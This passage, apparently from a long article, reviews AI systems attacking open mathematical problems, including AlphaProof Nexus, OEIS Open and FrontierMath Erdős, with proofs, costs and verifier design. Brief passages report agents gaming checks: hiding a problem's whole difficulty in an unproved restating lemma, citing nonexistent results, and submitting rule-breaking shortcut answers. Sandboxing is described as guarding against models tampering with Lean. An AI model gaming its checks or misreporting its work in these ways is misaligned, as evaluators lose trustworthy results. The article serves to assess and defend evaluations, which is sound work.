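The figure for all 144 questions could be anywhere from 7%, if the other 53 have no correct answers, to 44%, if they all do. It is probably somewhat higher than 11%, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than right, so people tend to finish checking the wrong ones first. Still, I expect it to be much closer to 11% than to 44%.

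A low figure is possible even if the validator did no worse on unsolved questions. In the test with known answers, it approved about 11% of wrong answers. At that rate, a model that answered all 500 unsolved questions incorrectly would get about 57 answers approved. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3-pro, got 75, and no other model got more than 44. Most of these approvals could be validator mistakes, so they are weak evidence that a model has solved anything.

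In a small check on 25 questions, Nie and colleagues also report that people agreed with the validator on at least 92% of answers from each of four models. This agreement offers limited reassurance because people and the validator both rejected nearly everything. The validator approved three of the 100 answers, and people accepted only one of those three.

Volunteers were meant to keep reviewing answers as new models came out, but the site still lists only ten solved questions, the same number as in September 2025, and nine models, none of them from 2026. Its only news item is the release of the paper in August 2025. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, with 88 approved answers, but no confirmed solutions. This could mean that all 88 are wrong or that few people have checked them, which is a risk when a test depends on volunteer experts.

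### What Lean would have changed

In Asher's thread on the Lean community's chat server, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), Barreto wrote that he had pushed for autoformalization, the translation of prose into Lean by an AI system. The idea was "shot down" because of the effort needed to check that the formal statements were right. Another reason, according to Feng and colleagues' paper, is that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature. Several of Aletheia's solutions rest on published theorems, which might have needed to be formalized first.

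They also write that formal verification cannot help with misread problems, earlier solutions or unacknowledged reuse, but this leaves out the largest group of failures. Joseph Myers pointed out in the same thread that if an AI system formalized its own work, this could help separate the 137 fundamentally flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones. (Google DeepMind later took the formal route with AlphaProof Nexus.)

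Whether this would have saved time overall depends on how hard the statements are to check. The team could have formalized only the problems with an approved answer and reviewed 212 statements instead of 212 proofs. Reviewing statements is usually less work, but the team would still have needed to know what Erdős meant, which they found very hard to establish.

A test that judges prose can cover more than one that requires formal proofs, but its verdicts are less certain. Aletheia got credit for finding five existing solutions in the literature, which is useful to mathematicians even though it requires no new proof. Much of UQ could not be written in Lean. For example, some questions ask for help identifying a book that the asker only partly remembers, and a formal proof can't establish which book it is.

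Nie and colleagues invited the people who posted the questions to review the answers, and they thank 24 Stack Exchange users for doing so. Someone who asked a question can often say directly whether an answer addresses it, whereas the Aletheia team had to reconstruct Erdős's intentions from his papers. But people who ask a mathematical question because they can't solve it may not be able to tell whether a long proof is correct.

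## AlphaProof Nexus: formal proof search on 353 Erdős statements

Aletheia worked in prose, but AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean from the start, so the compiler can reject invalid ones before anyone reads them. Google DeepMind ran it on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that were in the Formal Conjectures repository in early February 2026. It resolved nine, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026).

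The paper came out in May, and *Science* published a peer-reviewed version in October. Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) commented on that version in *KI in der Mathematik*. They saw clear progress but did not think existing systems could replace mathematicians.

### The basic agent

The user supplies a Lean file containing a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change. The simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, the basic agent, then repeats the following steps.

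1. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the file, reasons about the problem in prose and edits the file. It can add definitions and lemmas or fill in part of the proof.
2. Lean's compiler checks the file after each edit and returns any error messages, which the model uses to revise its attempt.
3. When the model ends the session, a separate program called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof assumes no forbidden axioms. If the check fails, the agent returns to the earlier version of the file.
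4. If the proof still contains a `sorry`, the model writes a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from the edited file. The new session receives nothing else from the old one.

An unfinished file of this kind is a proof sketch. It may derive the theorem from several lemmas, some still unproved. Several copies of the agent can work independently on the same statement, and all stop when one finds a complete proof.

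The instructions tell the model that some problems may be open but that it shouldn't be discouraged. They mention George Dantzig, who solved two famous unsolved problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

### AlphaProof and the shared sketches

Tsoukalas and colleagues built three more agents. One uses AlphaProof, the older theorem prover, to fill gaps in a proof sketch. AlphaProof may prove a lemma, disprove it or fail to do either. A proof goes into the sketch, while a disproof shows the model that its plan depends on a false claim. In an example from the paper, AlphaProof proved every step of a sketch for problem 125 except one large claim. The model split that claim into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all three.

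The evolutionary agent lets the copies share their sketches in a database, so that one copy can continue from another's work. Lean doesn't help much in choosing which sketch to continue, because it reports only whether a proof is complete, and a sketch with one `sorry` may be almost finished or hopeless. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks up to seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

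Always choosing the highest-rated sketch would risk missing better ideas. Among the 64 highest-rated sketches, the system instead picks the one with the largest value of

$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1},$$

where q is the sketch's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the system has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks among the 64. Suppose V is 100. The top-rated sketch, if the system has picked it nine times, scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A sketch that it has never picked scores at least 2, even with the lowest rating of the 64, so it gets a turn.

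The full agent combines AlphaProof with the shared sketches and runs ten copies at once. It also stores every lemma that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so no copy has to repeat the work.

### Results on Erdős problems and integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on the 353 Erdős statements and stopped each search after 3,000 sessions if it had found no proof. The agent resolved nine statements, a success rate of 2.5%. After each resolution, experts on the team checked that the formal statement matched the original conjecture. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the set consisted of whatever contributors had formalized, including separate parts and variants of the same problem. Nobody had chosen the statements for their difficulty or interest.

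The second trial used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which records sequences of whole numbers and their known and conjectured properties. The team began with 2,649 open conjectures. Gemini selected 500 that seemed nontrivial, interesting and suitable for automated proving but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. Eight of the translations stopped working after an update to Lean, which left 492. The proving agent proved 44 that also passed a manual review, which checked that the formalization was correct and that no earlier proof existed. Comparing this 8.9% success rate with the 2.5% for the Erdős statements means little, because Gemini selected the OEIS conjectures partly for their suitability for automated proving.

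To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the right opening terms of its sequence. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number. The counts for n = 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 5 and 8, so a definition that gave anything else would fail. This test can't detect a mistake in the conjecture itself, here an approximate formula for large n, so the manual review was still necessary. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that this conjecture had probably received little attention and that guessing the formula was much of the work. Later benchmarks have reused the 492 statements to compare models.

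The reported language-model cost of a successful Erdős proof was typically a few hundred dollars. This excludes about $60 per problem for AlphaProof and, more importantly, the cost of failed searches. If the 353 searches had cost an average of $300 each, a figure invented for illustration, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. The real figure could well be higher because unsuccessful searches ran to the limit.

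### The basic agent proves all nine

The team chose the full agent because, when it was planning the trial, simpler agents did poorly on competition problems. It later ran the other versions on the nine resolved statements, and the basic agent proved all of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the others.

The choice of language model mattered more. With either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent proved none of the nine. AlphaProof alone also proved none, even with about 64 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic agent's success to better language models and the compiler's feedback. They expect the full agent's advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve.

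We can't tell from this comparison which agent would resolve more open problems. The team ran the basic agent only on statements where the full agent had already succeeded, so it could at best match the full agent. It might have proved some of the other 344 statements.

### A short proof about van der Waerden numbers

One of the nine results has a proof short enough to give in full. For a whole number k, the van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue has k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. If 1, 2, 5 and 6 are red and 3, 4, 7 and 8 are blue, no three equally spaced numbers have the same colour, so W(3) is more than 8. Adding 9 to this colouring creates three such numbers, which are 1, 5 and 9 if it is red and 7, 8 and 9 if it is blue. Every other colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 also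 has three.

In 1981 Erdős asked whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that it does, because

$$W(k+1)\ \ge\ W(k)+k.$$

The construction starts with a colouring of the numbers below W(k) in which no k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. The next k numbers are then coloured in order. Each one is red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case it is blue.

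This procedure could fail only at a number n that would complete such a progression whether it were coloured red or blue. The k numbers n − r, n − 2r, …, n − kr would then all be red for some step size r, and the k numbers n − b, n − 2b, …, n − kb would all be blue for some step size b.

The original colouring contained no k equally spaced numbers of one colour, so each of these progressions includes a newly coloured number. The largest member of each progression, n − r or n − b, must therefore be new. Since there are only k new numbers and n is one of them, r and b are both at most k − 1.

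The number n − rb is b steps down the red progression and r steps down the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. The procedure therefore never fails. It colours W(k) + k − 1 numbers without creating k + 1 equally spaced numbers of one colour, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

Bloom noticed that the same argument works when the two colours have progressions of different lengths. The proof is short and a reader can check it in a few minutes, but this was one of the two problems where finding a proof cost much more with the basic agent than with the full one.

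### Seven problems, four of them clearly resolved

The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems on Bloom's list. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

| Problem | What the agent established | Outcome in the recount |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Answers to two of the three parts | Still open |
| 26 | A counterexample to a variant posed by Tenenbaum | Resolved |
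| 125 | A certain set of sums has lower density zero | Resolved |
| 138 | W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit | Still open |
| 152 | Large Sidon sets have many sums with no neighbouring sum | Resolved |
| 741 | Answers to both parts, the first under one reading | Marked as solved, but the first part needed interpretation |
| 846 | A counterexample about points in the plane with no three on a line | Resolved |

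The difficulty with problem 741 was the word "density". A set's natural density is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating, the set has no natural density, but it still has an upper density, which is the highest value the share keeps coming close to, and a lower density, which is the lowest.

The first part of problem 741 concerns a set A for which A + A, the set of sums of two members of A, has positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts whose own sets of sums both have positive density. The agent proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer to the amended question is yes. The question is still open for lower density.

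Problem 12, posed by Erdős and Sárközy in 1970, concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The first part asks whether such a set can have at least c√N members up to N, for some fixed c > 0 and all large N. The second asks, in effect, whether every such set must repeatedly become much sparser than the whole numbers. The agent showed that the answer to the second part is no by constructing a set that, for every ε > 0, has at least N^(1−ε) members up to N once N is large. This also settles the first part, because N^(1−ε) eventually exceeds √N when ε is small. The total of nine therefore includes two results, one of which implies the other. The third part, whether the reciprocals of such a set's members can add up to infinity, remains open.

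After the team posted these proofs, someone noticed that a minor change to the construction in the 1970 paper would answer both parts. The agent's constructions are also more complicated than they need to be. They consist of narrow, widely separated blocks of numbers, and each block avoids three equally spaced numbers so that b + c can't equal 2a. This condition is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a, so b + c is always more than 2a. Within a narrow block, b + c is also less than 3a, so a can't divide it. The kernel doesn't detect this kind of redundancy because it checks only that each step is valid.

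For problem 138, the agent resolved a question Erdős had asked, but not the main one, which is how fast W(k) itself grows, for example whether W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity. Summing the new inequality over successive k shows only that W(k) is at least roughly k²/2, which is far too weak to answer the main question.

Even the four clear resolutions were not equally new. Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample to Erdős's original version of problem 26, and the agent used a similar construction to disprove Tenenbaum's variant. An internal OpenAI model had independently solved problem 846, and commenters on Bloom's site pointed out that the result also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales.

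### Proofs of the wrong statement

Tsoukalas and colleagues name two Erdős problems for which the agent first proved a faulty formal statement: problem 125 and the first part of problem 741. The formal statement of problem 125 also used natural density at first, and the amended version uses lower density. They don't say how many Erdős problems were affected in total or how many OEIS proofs failed the manual review, so readers can't calculate what share of the accepted proofs answered the intended question. For Aletheia, that share was 6.5%.

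A similar problem arose outside the two large trials, with problem 57 on Ben Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

### Difficulties hidden in unproved lemmas

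Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the Erdős problems that the agent had failed to solve. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It did this despite instructions not to. For the Erdős–Straus conjecture, a comparable sketch would prove the easy case of even n and leave a lemma covering all odd n unproved.

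In other sketches, the unproved lemmas were supposedly established results from the literature, but people who looked into them found that the results didn't exist. Unlike the invented references that UQ's validator missed, these gaps remained visible as `sorry`, and the agent couldn't finish until it had replaced them.

These sketches had the best ratings even though leaving a proof's central idea unproved was unacceptable under the rating model's instructions. The raters may have overlooked the problem. But the ratings only compare sketches with one another, so the best of a poor group would still rank first. Either way, a high rating was not good evidence that a proof was nearly finished. The ratings could guide the search without creating false successes because Lean, not the rating model, checked whether a proof was complete.

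### What people learned from failed attempts

*“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026) reports that some mathematicians fear large-scale use of AI will weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. The team thinks even failed attempts can help people understand a problem. Lean has already checked the completed steps of a sketch, so a mathematician can concentrate on the lemmas that still lack proofs. This helps more when the agent has broken the problem into smaller pieces than when it has only restated it.

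The paper's best example concerns the graph reconstruction conjecture, which says that any finite graph with at least three vertices is determined by the collection of smaller graphs formed by deleting each vertex separately. The agent proved a restricted version for some bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with no edges inside either group. It failed to prove that a proposed method for reconstructing the full graph works, but its sketches clarified the structure of the problem and led the researchers to simpler versions of their conjectures.

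According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system. He chose suitable problems, checked solutions and helped write the proofs in ordinary language. He is also a coauthor of the paper, and its account of what mathematicians learned comes from people who collaborated on the project. The benefit they describe is plausible, but the team did not compare their progress with that of mathematicians working on the same problems without the sketches.

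## OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős: open conjectures under a fixed budget

Tsoukalas and colleagues reported how many statements AlphaProof Nexus attempted, so readers can calculate its success rate. Companies often omit that number when they announce AI solutions to open problems. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. The total cost would be below $20,000 if there were no failures, but could have reached $2 million if there were 990.

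The research group Epoch AI has since released two benchmarks, OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, that test AI models on open conjectures under conditions fixed in advance. The benchmarks address weaknesses that Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, found in most public evidence about AI systems' mathematical abilities. Adamczewski and Bloom group these weaknesses into four types and add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models.

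- Companies announce successes but rarely failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
- They seldom disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used.
- Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped, for instance by steering a model through its prompts.
- Part or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.
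- Nobody runs different models on the same problems under the same conditions, so it is unclear which models are better or when they first became able to solve such problems.

A fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and a ban on human help deal with all of these except contamination. Using open problems reduces contamination, though a model can still build on published ideas.

Tao's example of a controlled test is First Proof, the project behind the February 2026 challenge. In its second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. Because the solutions were in prose, 30 expert referees had to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and this work has to be repeated for every new system.

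### Earlier sets with checkable solutions

Two earlier benchmarks used only open problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, so they needed neither referees nor Lean. One of them, HorizonMath (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*), has 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and serve for calibration. A solution to any of the others would be an exact formula for a number known only approximately, a construction that beats the best published one, or an object that nobody has found.

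One problem, for example, asks for a formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation, but the benchmark doesn't require one, and a numerical match alone is strong evidence rather than proof.

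A program that computed the integral numerically would match too, so a language model screens the answers for forbidden shortcuts. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 50 answers that had the right numerical value but broke the rules. The best-scoring version solved 13 problems, seven from the calibration set and six that had been unsolved.

The other benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with a pilot set of 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Each problem has its own verifier, a program that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the pilot, the ideal would have been a random sample of all unsolved problems. Requiring a verifier excluded most problems that ask for a general proof, and it may also have favoured AI systems if they are especially good at finding concrete objects.

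Epoch AI considered using Lean for the pilot but decided against it. Lean lacked the foundations of many fields, and a solution might need concepts nobody had formalized even if the problem was easy to state. The group also worried that models would exploit obscure bugs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a later FAQ, adds that the group wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalize.

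Verifiers can usually confirm only one of the two possible answers. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares can all be orthogonal to one another, and the task in one HorizonMath problem is to find three that are. A model that proved no such trio exists would get no credit.

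Writing the verifiers was also hard. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not reliably recognize correct solutions. One of them, which the pilot had rated as a potential breakthrough, asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a knot. Judging a problem's importance in advance was difficult too. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported a solution to a problem rated "moderately interesting", but the group later dropped that problem as not notable enough.

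Some solutions also came from people and AI systems working together. When a team found a polynomial with a long-sought kind of symmetry, one member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first credited people alone, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was essential but not autonomous. A benchmark run without human help avoids the problem of dividing credit.

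### OEIS Open

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reuses the 492 formal conjectures about integer sequences from the AlphaProof Nexus trial. A model gets one attempt to resolve each conjecture in Lean, with at most $50 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

The basic agent is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. It can run commands, edit files and check how much time and money it has left. It has Lean, Mathlib and ordinary mathematical software, but no internet access. The model could tamper with its own copy of Lean, so only the text of its proof leaves the model's environment. A clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in a second environment, and SafeVerify, the checker that Google DeepMind also used, examines the result in a third.

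Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44, or 9%. A later check of Claude's submissions with Comparator, a newer tool, lowered the model's total to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

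Adamczewski takes the gap between 147 and 44 as a sign that a capable model with simple tools may do better than an elaborate search designed by people. But the comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. Google DeepMind's 44 results had also passed a manual review, whereas Adamczewski took the formal statements as they were and counted every proof the checker accepted.

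A better test kept the models the same and changed only the agent. Adamczewski ran three models on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each conjecture. In one variant, the models had access to 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In another, they could delegate work to copies of themselves and keep notes and to-do lists. Neither change improved the scores. With only 100 conjectures, the test could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

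The papers may have been of little use because mathematicians had written little about these sequences. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. This lack of references also raises doubts about how much the conjectures matter. Google DeepMind had told Gemini to leave out famous problems, and one prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the remaining conjectures.

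Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the subset of 100, at 44%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43%. Success rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, a model that resolved 44% at $200 per conjecture would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54%.

### Cheap results and wrong statements

One of the conjectures concerns whole numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13. According to the conjecture, 150 such numbers, all greater than 1, form an evenly spaced sequence with a gap of at most 2,025. An AI model disproved this for about $4, with an argument that is easy to follow.

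If two primes p and q have different last digits and a product of at most 150, d must be a multiple of at least one of them. Otherwise, the 150 numbers would leave every possible remainder when divided by pq, so one of them would be a multiple of both primes and have prime factors with different last digits, which isn't allowed. Checking the small primes shows that d must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and by 11 or 13, so it is at least 2,310, which is over the limit.

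Other cheap results did not address the original conjectures. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) announced the benchmark on a mailing list for contributors to the encyclopedia. Within three hours, Antti Karttunen, who had proposed the conjecture about sequence A379240, replied that its disproof was certainly wrong because the AI agent had confused two other sequences. Another contributor, D. S. McNeil, found a "disproof" that used n = 0, although the original conjecture covered only positive numbers. The AI model that summarized this proof had flagged the mismatch, so McNeil suggested a separate category for such cases.

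In another of the paper's examples, Neil Sloane, the encyclopedia's founder, conjectured in 2016 that a sequence matched one in somebody else's figure, apart from a shift. The formal version defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof took one line and cost $3.

Adamczewski advised scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5, and guessed that most of those that cost more than a few dollars were correctly formalized. A low cost is a rough warning, but it doesn't reliably separate correct formalizations from incorrect ones. The $4 disproof above answers the question as asked, while the paper lists a disproof of Karttunen's conjecture at $6. Nobody has reviewed all the accepted proofs, so 147 is an upper limit on how many of the original conjectures Claude Opus 4.8 resolved in that run.

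### Bloom's selection of 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős, released on September 1, 2026, uses the same prove-or-disprove format but much harder problems. Bloom had objected to treating his whole list as a benchmark because it mixes obscure questions with famous ones. For this set, he chose only open problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems at this level by August 2026.

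Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty. Where a problem contained several questions, he usually chose the hardest. For problem 138, that was the question of how fast the van der Waerden numbers grow, which AlphaProof Nexus had left open. Solving one problem should not immediately solve another, but seven of them concern Sidon sets, and Bloom concedes that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

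The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures represent the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, one for each possible answer. The answer must be 5, 6 or 7, unless the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. Google DeepMind's repository supplied 50 of the formal statements. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

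Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The agent includes the collection of papers and the note-keeping tools that made no difference in OEIS Open, in case future models make better use of them.

Writing a formal proof could use up much of the $300. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page prose proof. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A model that found a comparable argument during the benchmark would probably run out of money before finishing the formal proof and score zero.

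Some useful mathematics also receives no credit. If a model proved that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, many mathematicians would consider that the definitive result on the Erdős conjecture for now, but the benchmark would still count it as a failure.

### What Comparator guarantees

A submission counts only if Comparator accepts it. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, promises that an accepted theorem

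- has the same statement as the trusted copy,
- uses only the permitted axioms, and
- passes Lean's kernel.

Comparator builds the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on the computer. It then compares the wording of the two statements and every definition they depend on. If it compared only the wording, a submission could redefine "prime number" and prove an easy theorem that looked the same as the conjecture.

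Comparator also runs the whole submission through the kernel again. This is necessary because Lean has an option that turns off kernel checking, and Lean code can add a theorem without the kernel checking it.

The guarantees require a sound kernel, a sound sandbox, and that nobody has already compiled the submission on the same machine, since compiling it could have altered the trusted file. FrontierMath Erdős therefore runs the model and Comparator in separate environments.

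When a problem leaves a value blank, as the repository's version of Hadwiger–Nelson does, Comparator can accept an answer that merely restates the question. According to the documentation, a person or another program must check such answers. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the need for this check by splitting Hadwiger–Nelson into three fixed statements.

### Two of 68, and then five

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

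A difference of two out of 68 could easily be luck, but further attempts make luck an unlikely explanation. Adamczewski and Bloom reran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with different budgets and agent settings.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
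| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. If the other models had been equally good at these two problems, they would almost certainly have solved them in the benchmark run. GPT-6 Astra made two to five full attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures, 172 in total, and resolved none.

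Problem 1 is missing from the official score because of a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. As a result, failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by discarding any success that had cost more than $300, which removed the $405 disproof of problem 1. OpenAI had also used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to calculate its August figure of $2,000 per problem.

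The corrected score of two may be slightly lower than a properly run test would have produced. When the model had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining, and the model planned its work accordingly. It might have worked faster if it had known how much was really left.

### The cost of a resolution

Counting only successful attempts understates the cost of AI proofs. Adamczewski's average for Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open is $10 per resolved conjecture, but this apparently leaves out the 345 unsuccessful attempts. If each of those used its full $50 budget, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

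| Runs | Total cost | Conjectures resolved | Cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | up to $18,700 | 147 | up to $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, counted at the $300 limit | $20,300 | 2 | $10,100 |
| The same run at its actual cost | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All of GPT-6 Astra's attempts on FrontierMath Erdős | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

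Adamczewski and Bloom give a figure of roughly $10,000 per resolution, which they suggest is modest for an important open problem. I think this is fair as an average for the benchmark run, but it is a poor guide to what the next resolution would cost. The benchmark run produced three of the five resolutions. At least $180,000 of further spending added only two more, problems 548 and 571, at an average of at least $90,000 each. Some of that money was spent on repeated attempts at solved problems, so a more careful search would have cost less.

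None of these figures include the work of choosing the problems, reviewing the formal statements or understanding the proofs.

### The disproof of problem 1

Erdős called problem 1, which dates from 1931, when he was 18, "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, since its 16 subsets have the sums 0 to 15. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is only 7. The question is how small the largest member N can be in such a set of n numbers.

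The set has 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums all lie between 0 and nN, so N must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n for the sums to be different. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this lower limit to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. The powers of 2 give an upper limit of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.5 × 2ⁿ, on the smallest possible N, and the best earlier construction had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

Erdős conjectured that such improvements must stop somewhere, meaning that some constant c > 0 satisfies

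$$N \ge c\cdot 2^n$$

for every set of this kind. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such constant. For any ε > 0, however small, there are sets with N at most ε × 2ⁿ.

The proof constructs larger and larger square matrices of rational numbers whose determinants shrink towards zero. These matrices can be turned into sets whose subsets all have different sums. The proof doesn't determine how large n must be for a given ε, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably do so. A gap also remains between the new sets and Erdős and Moser's lower bound, so the true size of N is still unknown.

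No single set could have disproved the conjecture, because some smaller c would still be consistent with that set. A verifier that checks one set at a time could only have confirmed an improvement on 0.22. Disproving the conjecture required a general argument about infinitely many sets, a kind of solution that HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems mostly had to leave out.

### A short proof of a 1962 conjecture

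Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is about trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. It states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, for any k up to n. Mathematicians had proved many special cases since 1962.

For a graph with n vertices and m edges, GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the ways to list the vertices in order and mark one that shares an edge with the first. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. An argument by induction shows that if the graph doesn't contain some tree with k vertices, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. Dividing both numbers by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain every tree with k vertices.

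Bloom calls this proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He had warned that some of the selected problems might have simple solutions, and this one evidently did, even though experts had failed to solve it for six decades. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and experts will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five proofs but regards them as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers.

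### Seventeen solved by the end of October

As of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Its list separates solutions from official benchmark runs, solutions from Epoch's other attempts, and solutions found elsewhere, with or without AI. The September results included solutions to problems 74 and 126 from official runs and to problems 1, 548 and 571 from Epoch's other attempts. The other 12 solutions came later. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of the problems at once.

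Only the official runs follow the $300 limit, and the outside solutions again raise the problem of undisclosed attempts and costs, so 17 out of 68 is not equivalent to a score of 25%. The total does show that many of these conjectures could be solved by someone willing to go beyond the benchmark's budget or methods.

The published solutions will eventually enter training data. As of late October, the latest known training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing the problems solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

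This would keep the comparison fair but make it much less informative. Removing all 17 would lower GPT-6 Astra's score from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, the same score as the four models it had beaten. The remaining 51 would probably be harder on average, so a later model could improve considerably and still score zero.

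## OpenAI's 2026 proof releases and the work of checking them

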